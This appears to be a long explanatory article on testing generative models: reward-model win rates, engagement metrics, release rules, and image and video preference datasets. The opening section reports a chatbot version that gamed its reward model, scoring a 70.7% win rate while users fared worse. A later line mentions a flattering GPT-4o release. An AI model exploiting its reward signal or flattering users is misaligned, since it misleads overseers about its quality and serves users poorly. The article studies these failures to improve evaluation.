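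Version 12 had the highest reward-model win rate on user traffic, 70.7%, and the worst result with users. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed it towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. The test prompts came from real conversations held out of training, so the failure can't be explained by artificial prompts or by test prompts leaking into the training data. A perfectly weighted sample of traffic would not have prevented it, because the same reward model guided the training and scored the result. The side-by-side reward model also overrated version 12, with a win rate of 66.8%, presumably because both reward models were trained on the same annotators' choices.

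The reward model's accuracy on new data was itself a reason to doubt the 70.7% win rate. If a reward model matches people's choices on 62% of new pairs, the best of the figures above, and its mistakes favour neither version, it would choose the new version only 62% of the time even if people always preferred it. A win rate above 62% suggests that the model's mistakes mostly favour the new version.

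Meta had seen a milder form of this before the launch, when people as well as the reward model compared each version with the one before. People preferred the new version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 53.6% to 57.6% of the time. Nie and colleagues report no human win rates for the versions released after the launch. A sample of 100 human comparisons, with a margin of error of about 10 points, would probably have been enough to discredit the 70.7% if people had been roughly indifferent to version 12.

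It is less certain that version 12 did any harm. The margin of error on the fall in depth almost reaches zero. With 16 independent results in the table, there would be a one-in-three chance of at least one apparently significant fall even if no version had changed anything. But the test rules out the large improvement that the reward model's scores suggested. It is also unclear what the reward model was overrating. Nie and colleagues mention heavy use of emoji, but by their own figures emoji appeared in 16.7% of version 12's replies, compared with 20.2% of version 10's.

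After this failure, Meta decided that reward-model win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The table gives little support for that limit. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded it on user traffic and were among the best releases, so the rule would have blocked them as well as the failed version. Across the eight releases, the correlation between the win rate on user traffic and the change in depth is about 0.1. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, although version 14 scored 68.1%, and elsewhere they describe holding win rates below 70%.

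Version 12 stands out more for the 27-point gap between its two win rates; the next largest gap was 11 points, for version 14. A large gap is a sensible warning sign, but any rule chosen after a single failure will fit that failure, whether or not it predicts others. A ceiling on the win rate would also flag models that win by a lot because they are much better. A team with a different product should have people judge a few hundred of the same pairs as its reward model for each release, to learn how far it can trust that model.

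A model that has overfitted its reward model may also be a poor starting point for the next round of training. In the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, such models were hard to repair with further training, and restarting each round from the model as it was before reinforcement learning was the most reliable approach. Meta starts its training from Llama 3.1, which may have helped version 13 recover.

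### What engagement leaves out

Engagement is a better measure of quality for a product that people use for company or entertainment than for one they use to get something done. A tax assistant that gives a vague answer scores higher on conversation depth than one that gives the right deadline in its first reply, because the user sends three more messages instead of leaving.

Depth can also rise because people leave. Suppose 60 people use a chatbot in a week, with 40 sending 14 messages each and 20 sending two each, for an average of 10. If a new model drives away the 20 light users, depth rises 40%, to 14, while total messages fall from 600 to 560. Breadth would show the loss, so the two measures should always appear together.

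Both are averages, so they can hide a serious fault in one group. Version 13 had the largest gain in depth of any release, but it passed Meta's check of whether replies were in the user's language only 58% of the time in Spanish and 45% of the time in Hindi written in Latin letters. By version 15, the figures were 98% and 87%.

A seven-day test also misses slow changes. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a Llama model to be warmer or colder and had about 2,000 British adults talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the warmer, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. That lead shrank by about 0.36 points per conversation, to 4 points by the twentieth. A one-week test would have recorded an average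 lead of about 10 points, more than twice what remained after four weeks.

People with the warmer versions felt more sadness when conversations ended, and they did not find those versions more helpful. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to anyone's psychological or social health after four weeks. Study participants may react differently from users who choose to talk to a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of AI companions and found that sustained use was associated with lower well-being later. The effects were small and indirect, and lonely people may simply use companions more. Neither study shows that Meta's characters harm anyone, but both are reasons not to treat a rise in engagement as proof that a model is good for its users.

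### A release rule

The team should write its release rule before it sees any results. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule for product changes. At least one success measure must improve, and every guardrail (a measure that must not get much worse) must stay within a tolerance set in advance. No measure may get significantly worse, and the experiment must pass validity checks, such as whether the two groups have the intended sizes.

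Each guardrail adds another way to reject a good model by chance. If ten independent guardrails each have an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, all ten will pass only 11% of the time. With one success measure and three guardrails, each of the four needs a 95% chance of passing to keep the overall chance at 80%. That requires about 1.75 times as many users as an 80% chance for each, so a team should limit its guardrails to harms that would change its decision.

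For a generative model, the rule could have four stages:

1. People compare the new model with the current one on a production-representative set. The whole 95% interval around the weighted win rate must be above 50%.
2. In each stratum that the team named in advance, the results must rule out a win rate below 40%.
3. On targeted tests for known failures, and on replayed traffic for the more common ones, the new model must do no worse than the current one, within a tolerance set for each failure.
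4. The team runs a staged A/B test, starting with a small share of users and using a few guardrails.

With 2,400 equally weighted, independent comparisons, the first stage requires a win rate above 52%. If the new model's main advantage is that it costs less, the team might accept a lower limit of 48%, as long as it decides this beforehand. Humans must judge the comparisons. A model judge's scores can add precision after correction, but the reward model used in training should not be used as a judge.

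The second stage requires about 270 comparisons per stratum for an equally good model to have a 95% chance of passing. A stricter limit of 45% would require about 1,080. Few teams can collect that many for every language and task, so it makes sense to use the stricter limit only where a small decline would matter, such as for medical questions.

The A/B test could begin with 1% of users for three days. For a product that receives ten million requests a month, the test would cover about 10,000 requests. If an automatic check that reliably detects a serious fault finds no cases among them, the true rate is probably below 0.03%. The team can then give the new model to 10% of users for two full weeks. After the general release, the team should keep a small random group on the old model for two or three months to catch effects that fade or build up slowly.

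The main outcome should be as close as possible to what users came for. For a coding assistant, it could be the number of changes that are still in the program a week later, and for a support chatbot, the number of customers who don't come back with the same problem. The team should calculate margins of error from each user's total, as Meta did here, rather than treat every message as independent, as Meta did in its experiment with hearts.

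Several findings should stop a release even if the averages look good:

- The new model has a severe failure that the current model doesn't have, such as revealing another customer's data.
- A named stratum fails its test. The team may still be able to release the model for other requests and keep the old one for that group.
- The reward model prefers the new model much more often than people do. Someone should read the pairs on which they disagree before the team continues.
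- Expert testers say that something is wrong and nobody can explain it. OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o after giving such a warning less weight than good test results.
- The A/B groups differ in size by more than chance would explain. This says nothing about the model, but the test is invalid and the team has to find the fault and run it again.

A fall in engagement alone doesn't belong on this list. If people prefer the new model's answers but use the product less, the team should read a sample of conversations to find out whether users are leaving satisfied or giving up.

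## Image and video generators

A request for a picture usually has many more good answers than a request for text. Someone who types "Portrait of a giant, fluffy, ninja teddy bear" leaves the pose, lighting, setting and style to the model, so two excellent images may have little in common except their subject. Prompts also tend to be short, with a median of 27 words in *FIRM-Video* (2026), a dataset of ratings of generated videos.

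Many image products let the user choose between several images. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected users' picks from Midjourney, which makes four images for each prompt. Each pick gives three preference pairs, but they give less information than three independent judgements because they share a winner.

Showing several images can also change which model is better. Suppose model A makes a usable image 40% of the time on every prompt, while model B always makes one on half of the prompts and never on the rest. If judges see one image from each model, B looks better, with 50% usable. If users see four, A gives them at least one usable image 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴), while B still does so only 50% of the time. Judges should therefore see as many images per prompt as the product shows.

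### Beauty, fidelity and defects

Judges of images weigh how attractive an image is, whether it shows what the prompt asked for, and whether it has visible defects such as a sixth finger. If the only question is "Which do you prefer?", each judge decides how much each of these matters. For example, if a user asks for a red bicycle against a blue door, one model might produce a beautiful scene with a blue bicycle, and another an accurate but dull picture. If half of the judges choose each image, the models look similar, even though the first needs to follow instructions better and the second needs better lighting.

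Rating video models on only one quality can miss large changes in another. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports ByteDance's ratings of its own models, in which a score of at least 3 out of 5 counts as usable. From Seedance 1.5 to 2.0, the share of videos with usable motion rose from 47% to 98%, while the share with usable aesthetics went from 97% to 96%. The average aesthetics rating rose from 3.19 to 3.67, but rating aesthetics alone would not have revealed the improvement in motion. In *FIRM-Video*, scores for visual quality also cluster near the top, while scores for following instructions and scene coherence vary widely.

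Judges can assess each quality separately by comparing the same pair several times. In *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), three professional judges compared each pair on relevance to the prompt, defects, beauty and complexity in turn. A team that does this still needs a rule for choosing the overall winner. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave judges of image pairs a strict order of priority: match to the prompt, then distorted structure, then texture, then beauty. For training, they used separate reward models for match to the prompt, beauty and portraits, and changed the weights by type of request, giving accuracy more weight for lettering.

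Xu and colleagues also found that a reward model trained on scores from 1 to 5 produced better images than one trained on comparisons. Their published evidence is a set of example images. The two datasets also differed in more than format, since the prompts for the scored images came from portrait photographs and the judges followed different instructions. The finding is a reason to try absolute scores but not to give up comparisons.

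### Pick-a-Pic and FID

In 2023, researchers outside the large companies had little preference data from people who used image generators. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application to collect some. A user wrote a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. Their experiments used 583,747 training comparisons from 4,375 users recruited through social media. Each of the 500 test prompts came from a different user, so no one person's habits could dominate the test.

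Friends and colleagues of the researchers were poor at guessing what these users would choose. They could see the prompt and both images but did not know what the user had in mind. They scored 68.0%, with half credit for some ties, compared with 56.8% for random guesses. PickScore, a scoring model trained on the users' choices, reached 70.5%.

The standard measure of image quality at the time was FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. It converts generated images and real photographs into lists of visual features, then compares the average and spread of the two sets. A low score means the sets are similar. FID does not use the prompts, so the score would stay the same if every image were matched to the wrong prompt.

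Kirstain and colleagues tested FID on 100 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. They ran three models at three guidance settings each, where stronger guidance tends to make images more vivid, and asked people to rank the nine images for each caption. Win rates from the human rankings correlated at 0.917 with those from PickScore and −0.900 with those from FID. People generally preferred the settings with worse FID scores, probably because they like vivid images, which look less like amateur photographs. Nine combinations of model and setting are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but FID was clearly a bad guide to what people liked.

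This experiment doesn't show whether captions can stand in for users' prompts, although it is sometimes cited as evidence against using them as test prompts. The people, PickScore and FID all judged images made from the same captions. A direct test would have people rank the same nine settings on both captions and users' prompts. Kirstain and colleagues compared PickScore with users' own choices on users' prompts and found a correlation of 0.790 across 45 settings. This was lower than in the caption experiment, but the models and judges also differed, so the prompts may not explain the difference.

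The argument against testing with captions is that they describe different images from the ones users request. A typical caption is "A man riding a bike past a train traveling along tracks", while a user of the application asked for "Giant ice cream cone melting and creating a river through a city". The argument is a good one, since few people need a generator for the first image. It shows that captions leave out much of what users want, but not that testing with users' prompts would change which model wins.

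### Where test prompts come from

Researchers still use several older prompt sets. Google researchers assembled DrawBench in 2022 to test particular skills. PartiPrompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026), has 1,632 English prompts that test a broad range of abilities. The prompts in HPDv2, a preference dataset from 2023, are captions and users' prompts that ChatGPT rewrote. Its 3,200 test prompts are divided equally among four styles. Arena, the comparison website that began with chatbots, has a log of visitors' image prompts.

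| Prompts | Origin | What they over-represent |
|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO captions | Descriptions of amateur photographs | Ordinary people, objects and scenes |
| DrawBench | Researchers' tests of skills | Counting, positions, lettering and odd combinations |
| PartiPrompts | Researchers' tests of many abilities | Complicated descriptions |
| HPDv2 test prompts | Rewritten captions and users' prompts | Animation, concept art and painting |
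| Pick-a-Pic | Users of a web application in 2023 | Enthusiasts, and the prompting fashions of that year |
| Arena | Visitors who compare models | People curious about new models |

The last column is partly a judgement based on how each set was made, because nobody has published the mix of requests that a large commercial image product receives. Arena's log is the closest public substitute. Arena analysed over four million prompts and classified about 43% as photorealistic and cinematic images and about 10% as 3D work, with some prompts in several categories. Only a quarter of HPDv2's test prompts ask for photographs.

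The proportions matter because models have different strengths. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall on Arena but sixth for portraits. If a company sells portraits but chooses a model by its overall ranking, it has the mix gap described earlier.

Arena also removes about 15% of prompts as noise, such as requests for a video or a written résumé, or for edits to an image that the user forgot to upload. After it did so, the scores of strong models rose and those of weak ones fell, as one would expect if votes on such prompts are nearly random. But real users do forget attachments, so a developer whose assistant can reply in words should keep the requests with missing images and test whether the assistant asks for the image.

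Video datasets often have the same problem with captions. *VA-Judger* (2026), which covers video with sound, takes its prompts from descriptions of videos on the web. Those descriptions represent what people film and upload, but people presumably want a generator mainly for things they can't film.

### Current datasets, websites and company tests

HPSv3 is a scoring model trained on one of the largest sets of image preferences, with 1.17 million comparisons. The prompts came from HPDv2, descriptions of professional photographs, and Midjourney's users. Except for the Midjourney picks, 9 to 19 people judged each pair. To qualify, judges had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. This requirement excludes careless judges, but also careful ones who don't share the artists' taste.

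The scorer agreed with 76.9% of choices in its own test set and 72.8% of choices by Pick-a-Pic's users, slightly better than PickScore's 70.5%. Ma and colleagues had judges consider beauty, match to the prompt and coherence in a single choice, so a developer can't tell from a low score which of the three went wrong.

Public rankings differ in whose prompts they use. Arena uses prompts written by its visitors, whereas Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes English prompts written to cover ten uses and nine abilities. Each of the 90 combinations has equal weight, so floor plans count as much as social media images. The architecture results are useful to an architect, but the overall score does not represent any particular company's traffic. Artificial Analysis consults real users' prompts, uses screened judges and replaces some prompts every month.

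One of its reasons for retiring a prompt is that the higher-rated model wins no more often than chance. Dropping such prompts exaggerates the difference users will notice, as does dropping pairs of near-identical replies.

Companies' own tests vary even more:

- For the first Qwen-Image, Alibaba recruited more than 200 evaluators and collected at least 10,000 comparisons for each model. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) explains that prompts involving Chinese text were left out because most competitors could not reliably produce it. That is fair to the competitors but hides a difference that Chinese customers would care about.
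- Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, had language models draft 1,000 prompts, which artists then reviewed and rewrote. Half are long and half are short by design. Eighty people from art academies supplied the ratings that trained a model judge, with at least three reviews for each image.
- ByteDance used 300 text-to-video prompts and 300 image-to-video prompts for *Seedance 1.0* (2025), based on an analysis of what users ask for. Film directors helped to write the criteria. For Seedance 2.0, the company brought in experts from advertising and game production.

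Many papers report less than this. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2025) reviewed how earlier image papers ran their human evaluations and found no standard number of judges. Often the papers didn't report the number.

Developers also report results from public votes. Qwen-Image-2.0's arena rating rose from 1115 to 1193 after the reinforcement learning that Xu and colleagues describe. On the usual scale, a 78-point lead means winning about 61% of direct comparisons. Visitors to that site clearly preferred the newer version, but a developer with different customers would need to repeat the comparison on those customers' requests.

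### Photographs as the preferred image

A preference between two flawed images shows which is better but not what a good one would look like. If both show a hand with six fingers and the judge picks the one with softer light, training makes soft light more likely but doesn't correct the fingers. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by using real photographs as the preferred image in each pair.

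Researchers built one set of preference pairs without anyone having to compare images. They started with 25,096 professional photographs from the HPSv3 dataset and kept the more colourful ones. Software found the most eye-catching part of each photograph, and an old image model repainted it, usually badly. Each photograph was paired with its repainted version. The researchers discarded pairs with little visible damage, which left 4,041, and kept the 512 whose photographs had the highest PickScore.

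Training had two stages. First, the model learned to give real photographs a higher likelihood than its own images. It then trained on the pairs with a version of DPO for image generators, with the photograph as the chosen image and the damaged copy as the rejected one. Chen and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and compared the results with ordinary DPO on about 851,000 pairs from a later version of Pick-a-Pic. These are the larger model's average scores on DrawBench:

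| Automatic score | Before training | 851,000 preference pairs | 512 photograph pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.70 | 22.80 |
| HPSv3 | 10.03 | 10.79 | 12.77 |
| DeQA (perceptual quality) | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.26 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 5.44 | 5.44 | 5.55 |

Matching 851,000 human choices with 512 automatically selected pairs would save a lot of work, but two of these scores are not independent of the training data. PickScore was used to help select the pairs. When Chen and colleagues skipped all the selection steps for the smaller model, its gain in PickScore fell from 0.39 to 0.23, below the 0.38 from ordinary DPO. HPSv3 had been trained on the dataset that supplied the photographs, so the large gain in its score may partly reflect a style it was trained on. DeQA is better evidence because it was not used to choose the pairs. The method also still depends on human preferences,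 because PickScore was trained on choices made by Pick-a-Pic's users.

Another of their experiments suggests that the preferred images may not have to be real photographs. The smaller model got higher results on all six automatic scores when trained with popular AI-generated images from the website Civitai than with photographs. The scorers may be biased toward the look of popular AI images. If they aren't, the preferred image has to be good, but it can come from either a camera or a model.

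Eighteen people compared images for 60 HPDv2 prompts, 15 in each style, and a majority vote decided the winner for each prompt. On the 30 anime and concept-art prompts, the model trained on photographs beat the original model on 22, so the benefit extended beyond realistic images. It beat the DPO model on 19 of the 30 (63%), but the margin of error was about 17 points, too wide to show that it was better.

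The test prompts are a poor match for production use. Researchers wrote DrawBench and PartiPrompts to test models' abilities, and the prompts for the human test gave four styles equal weight. Only the Pick-a-Pic prompts, used for the smaller model, came directly from users, and those users were enthusiasts. All the tests asked for a new image from text alone, so they did not cover edits to uploaded images, such as changing the background of a customer's product photograph.

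The models are also far behind current ones. In Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which lists models released up to September 2026, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium ranks 150th of 165 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranks last. Based on the ratings, 3.5 Medium would beat the leader in about one of every 13 comparisons. Photographs probably improve a model less when it already generates convincing ones.

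A similar shortcut exists for video. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses 64,390 pairs, and when a pair contains one real and one generated video, it automatically labels the real one as preferred. A reward model trained this way may learn to recognise camera footage, which would be a problem if a product's users mostly want cartoons. For logos, diagrams and comics, a developer could use finished work that designers have approved as the preferred example in each pair, then have people judge the trained model's outputs on recent requests from the developer's own users.
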